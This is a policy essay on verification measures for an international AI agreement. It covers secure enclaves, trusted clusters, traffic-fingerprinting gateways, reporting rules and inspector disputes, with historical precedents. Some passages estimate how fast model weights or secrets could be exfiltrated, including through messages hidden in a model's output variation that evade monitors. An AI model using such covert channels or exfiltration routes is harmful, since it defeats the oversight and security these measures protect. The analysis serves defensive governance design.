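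Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) believe the test they report in *Double Blind Evals* is the first of this kind to protect both a company's leading-class model and another organisation's secret questions. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI tests, supplied questions that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyber attacks. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, ran the evaluation on a single Nvidia H100 chip. A 2024 trial had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five lines of test data.

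The system runs code only after both parties approve it. Either can hide parts of its own code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The pilot did not fully meet this standard because Google's engineers could not remove all their proprietary functions in time, so AVERI agreed to run some code that it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the proof of which software was running. Outsiders still saw the model's answers, because AVERI's staff read and judged them.

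Those compromises made sense among partners, and many of the people who wrote the paper work for Google. A treaty inspector could not accept them, because he would be relying on the company under inspection to vouch for itself.

Enclaves have a more basic weakness in an inspection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's design, explains that users must trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware. A cloud company's customers usually can, but inspectors would have to trust a government they suspect of cheating. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks on enclaves that researchers disclosed in 2025, both carried out with physical access to the machine. Guarding the premises makes such attacks harder, but does little to reassure inspectors if the host supplies all the guards.

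Baker and colleagues would use small "trusted clusters", groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. The company would rerun samples of its declared work there, and the inspectors would check that the results matched. Nobody has built such a cluster for a treaty, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls mutually trusted computers "a tall order". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for a lower standard, in which the equipment has to show that someone has tampered with it but does not have to resist every attack. That is more realistic, though inspectors who find a broken seal still do not know what the host took or changed before they found it.

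The hardware is improving quickly. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that enclaves on AI chips did not yet work across several chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described Nvidia systems that also encrypt the links between chips. These systems are enough to test larger models, but the biggest training runs use thousands of chips in many machines, and Trask and colleagues list large clusters as future work. Ordinary customers cannot rely on the technology yet either. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors' interfaces for running AI models and found that none offered Nvidia's enclave protection.

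Other equipment could reduce what inspectors need to know about a model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current drawn by a working Nvidia H200 chip, as a way to check the owner's claims about what the chip was doing. A current sensor exposes much less than a copy of the code. It has to withstand deception as well as work in a laboratory, because a host could try to disguise forbidden training as ordinary use.

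Meters built into the chips might be harder to fool, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. He considers physical inspection ready now but says enclaves for this purpose still need research. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore depend heavily on human inspectors and on the rules about who employs them and what they may report.

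Even a perfect sealed computer would reveal some information through its answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰), so an inspector who could ask whatever he liked might work out a model's size or the mix of its training data. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand. This would weaken detection, because the inspector could not immediately follow up a suspicious answer with a question not on the list.

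Sealed analysis would have changed nothing in Korea or Vietnam, where inspectors relied on what they could see. It would have been more useful in Iraq, where UNSCOM gave raw recordings to three governments because it could not decode them itself.

### What a slow connection protects

If the inspectorate runs all communications, inspectors cannot use their embassies' radios or diplomatic mail. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors send coded messages to headquarters on their own approved equipment. The OPCW keeps custody of the equipment, and the host may check at the border that each device is the approved one. The inspectorate can also limit how much data leaves the site and keep a record of each message.

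Suppose that an inspector, or someone who has bugged his equipment, wants to steal a model with one trillion weights. Each weight takes up two bytes, so the model is 2 terabytes. The only way out is a link that carries 1 megabit per second, and the thief can use all of it without interruption:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days

Now suppose that he wants to send a 50-kilobyte note on the company's training methods, which is roughly 8,000 words of plain text:

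50,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 0.4 seconds

Limits on data flow protect a model's weights but not a note describing methods. Sending the weights would keep the link at full capacity for six months, which somebody should notice, but nobody would notice the 0.4 seconds needed to send the note. At 1,000 bits per second, the weights would take about 500 years to send, but the note would still take less than seven minutes. A link too slow for the note would also be too slow for an honest inspection report, which might be just as long.

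They do not protect weights perfectly either. A thief could send the model in 46 days by compressing each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality, or could avoid using the link by getting a portable drive past the guards.

Companies already limit outgoing data to guard against other kinds of theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as one that does so to protect its models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, under a treaty, all of a data centre's traffic would pass through a gateway. The gateway would send the inspectors only hashes of the traffic, and the host would keep the originals. The inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have the matching records checked in a separate secure facility. If the host had misreported one record in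 a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it.

The gateway's main purpose is to stop the host from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work, but it would also protect the host from the inspectors. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, would give the host a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The host could then confirm that they were receiving only hashes, without having to trust a chip that the other side might have altered. So far the gateway is a design with some software simulation, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

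Their own estimates show that closing every gap is hard. A model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and someone who controlled the model could hide a message in that variation, at about a tenth of a bit per token. In the worst case, where the thief controls all the answers, a cluster of 200,000 chips at full output could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send the 2-terabyte model in under five days. A single chip in that cluster would need about half an hour to leak the 50-kilobyte note. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a statistical alarm for such hidden messages and reaches much the same conclusion, that monitoring can greatly slow the theft of a whole model but cannot stop small secrets from leaking.

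Requiring inspectors to use the inspectorate's own communications would have inconvenienced the Polish service in Korea, but its officers could still have carried notes out on American planes or remembered what they saw. The Canadians in Vietnam could have waited to report until they went home. The rule hardly weakens detection as long as the link works, although inspectors might have to do without quick advice from specialists in their own countries.

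### Reports that the host can read

Governments will not give up AI projects on an inspector's word alone, so they need to receive some of what inspectors find. Under declared and bounded reporting, the treaty specifies what information goes to governments, in what form, and who else gets a copy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors give the host their preliminary findings in writing before they leave, along with a list of everything they are taking away. The final report contains only facts relevant to compliance, and the host can add comments. Inspectors may not record unrelated information they happen to learn.

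In AI inspections, governments might be told how many chips are at a site, whether a sample of declared work matched the records, and whether inspectors were refused access. If governments insisted on seconding their own inspectors, the treaty could let those inspectors report home on the same form, with a copy for the host.

Of the seven rules, this one fits the Canadian case best. Ottawa would have had to list Britain, the United States and France as readers, or break the agreement by writing to them. The rule would have allowed a report on refugees whom the Viet Minh had turned back, but not photographs of burning oil tanks. If the other delegations already knew about the sharing, as Seaborn claimed, Canada would have lost little by declaring it. But Lester Pearson insisted on secrecy, which suggests he expected openness to cause problems.

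The Americans asked Seaborn about war weariness and party factions, so a report limited to the truce could not have included the answers. The rule would have had much less effect on the Polish officers, who could have filed a routine report on replaced tanks and sent everything else to the Second Directorate.

The drawback is that the host learns what the inspectors suspect. If they ask in a report for more detail about one building, the host knows which building to clean up. An inspector may also find evidence of something dangerous that the form does not cover, so the treaty would need to let inspectors report urgent cases confidentially to the head of the inspectorate.

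Software could help enforce declared reporting. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a sealed AI service that must show its user every report it sends to the company running it. In the test, user and company received identical copies of a report, which did not repeat the user's secret. But the AI model itself filtered the report, so the log would have recorded a leak without preventing it. Such a record would still have been valuable in Vietnam, where historians needed decades to piece together what Canada had passed on.

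### A separate messenger

If the messenger role is kept apart from inspection, inspectors may talk to the host about access, equipment and findings, but may not carry offers or threats between governments. Governments that need a go-between appoint an envoy who has no part in judging compliance. The envoy does not enter the sites, and the inspectors do not see the envoy's messages.

This rule protects the inspectors' independence more than it protects secrets. An inspector who hopes for another meeting with the prime minister has a reason to be lenient with the prime minister's officials. There is no sign that Seaborn was, but he used the impressions of ICSC officers to answer American questions. Under a strict rule, those officers' observations would have stayed within the commission.

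The rule would have ended the Seaborn missions in their existing form, though perhaps not Canadian mediation. Chester Ronning was not on the commission, but he needed a commissioner to arrange his 1966 trip, so an envoy with no link to the commission might have had trouble reaching Hanoi in 1964. The rule would therefore mainly hamper diplomacy. When two governments have no embassies in each other's capitals, inspectors may be the only people who can travel between them. The United States and China have embassies and, since September 2026, a channel for reporting AI incidents, so they would have little reason to use inspectors as intermediaries.

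### Obstruction and accusations of espionage

Each of these safeguards also gives the host a way to obstruct inspections. It can refuse the best inspectors, shroud the important rooms, reject equipment at the border or argue for months about which questions inspectors may put to a sealed computer. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had become a bigger obstacle than the technology, even though everyone involved wanted the test to succeed. A government that wanted such a test to fail could block it just by insisting on very strict security.

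An accusation of espionage is even more powerful, because it can end inspection altogether, and it can be both true and a pretext, as Hańderek found in South Korea. Iran acted similarly in 2025, although nobody has produced good evidence for its charge of spying. After Israel's attacks in June, the deputy speaker of the Iranian parliament said that the IAEA could install no new cameras at nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran escalates standoff with UN nuclear watchdog*. Iran International reported that the president enacted a law suspending cooperation until Iran received security guarantees. Murphy's *IAEA pulls inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on* reports that the agency withdrew its last inspectors that week. Eleven months later, it still could not fully monitor the programme, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA’s inability to enter Iran blocks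 oversight of nuclear program* (2026). Iran had other reasons to shut inspectors out, having just been bombed, and replacing the inspectors would not have given it the guarantees it wanted.

One response to obstruction is reciprocal access. If China turned away a team, the United States could cancel an equal number of Chinese visits, so each government would lose something by obstructing. This works only if both governments value what they see on the other's territory. In Korea, the Americans learned so little from the northern ports that they had little to lose, and Rhee's government would have welcomed the end of inspection on both sides. Iran has no inspectors of its own in Israel or the United States, so it would have no access to lose. Under reciprocity, one false accusation could also lead to lost inspections in both countries.

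States would find it harder to make careless accusations if an independent body judged them. When a member state alleges a breach of secrecy, the OPCW's Director-General must promptly investigate. Disputes between that state and the organisation go to a Confidentiality Commission. The OPCW says the commission has 20 experts in fields such as military security and the chemical industry, who are nominated by governments but serve in a personal capacity. An AI treaty could give a similar panel a deadline of a few weeks and let it hear secret evidence in private.

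Such a panel of independent judges can expose an unfounded accusation, but it can also clear a spy who hides the evidence well. In 1955 it would have asked Seoul for names, dates and documents. Seoul published none, and if it had nothing more in its files, the panel would probably have dismissed the complaint. That decision would have been wrong about the Polish officers, because the best proof of their spying was in Warsaw.

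It is therefore better not to require proof before removing an inspector. The host could refuse a fixed number of inspectors a year without giving reasons, much as lawyers in some courts may reject a few jurors. Beyond that number, it would have to convince the panel. The inspectorate would keep a reserve of inspectors whom the host had already accepted, so that it could send a replacement at once and the inspection could continue. The Convention's 30-day delay before an objection takes effect would be too long in an AI laboratory, where a spy could learn a great deal in a month. An accused inspector could instead leave the sensitive rooms the same day and hand his work to a colleague.

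The Korean teams could not work without Poles or Czechoslovaks, so one accusation could stop a team. A treaty could prevent this by letting any qualified inspector fill a vacancy.

Replacing inspectors would not have satisfied Rhee, who wanted the Swiss and Swedes gone as well. But it would have given the Americans something to offer him in August 1955, when they were still protecting the teams. Rhee would then have had to explain why the new inspectors were no better than the old ones.
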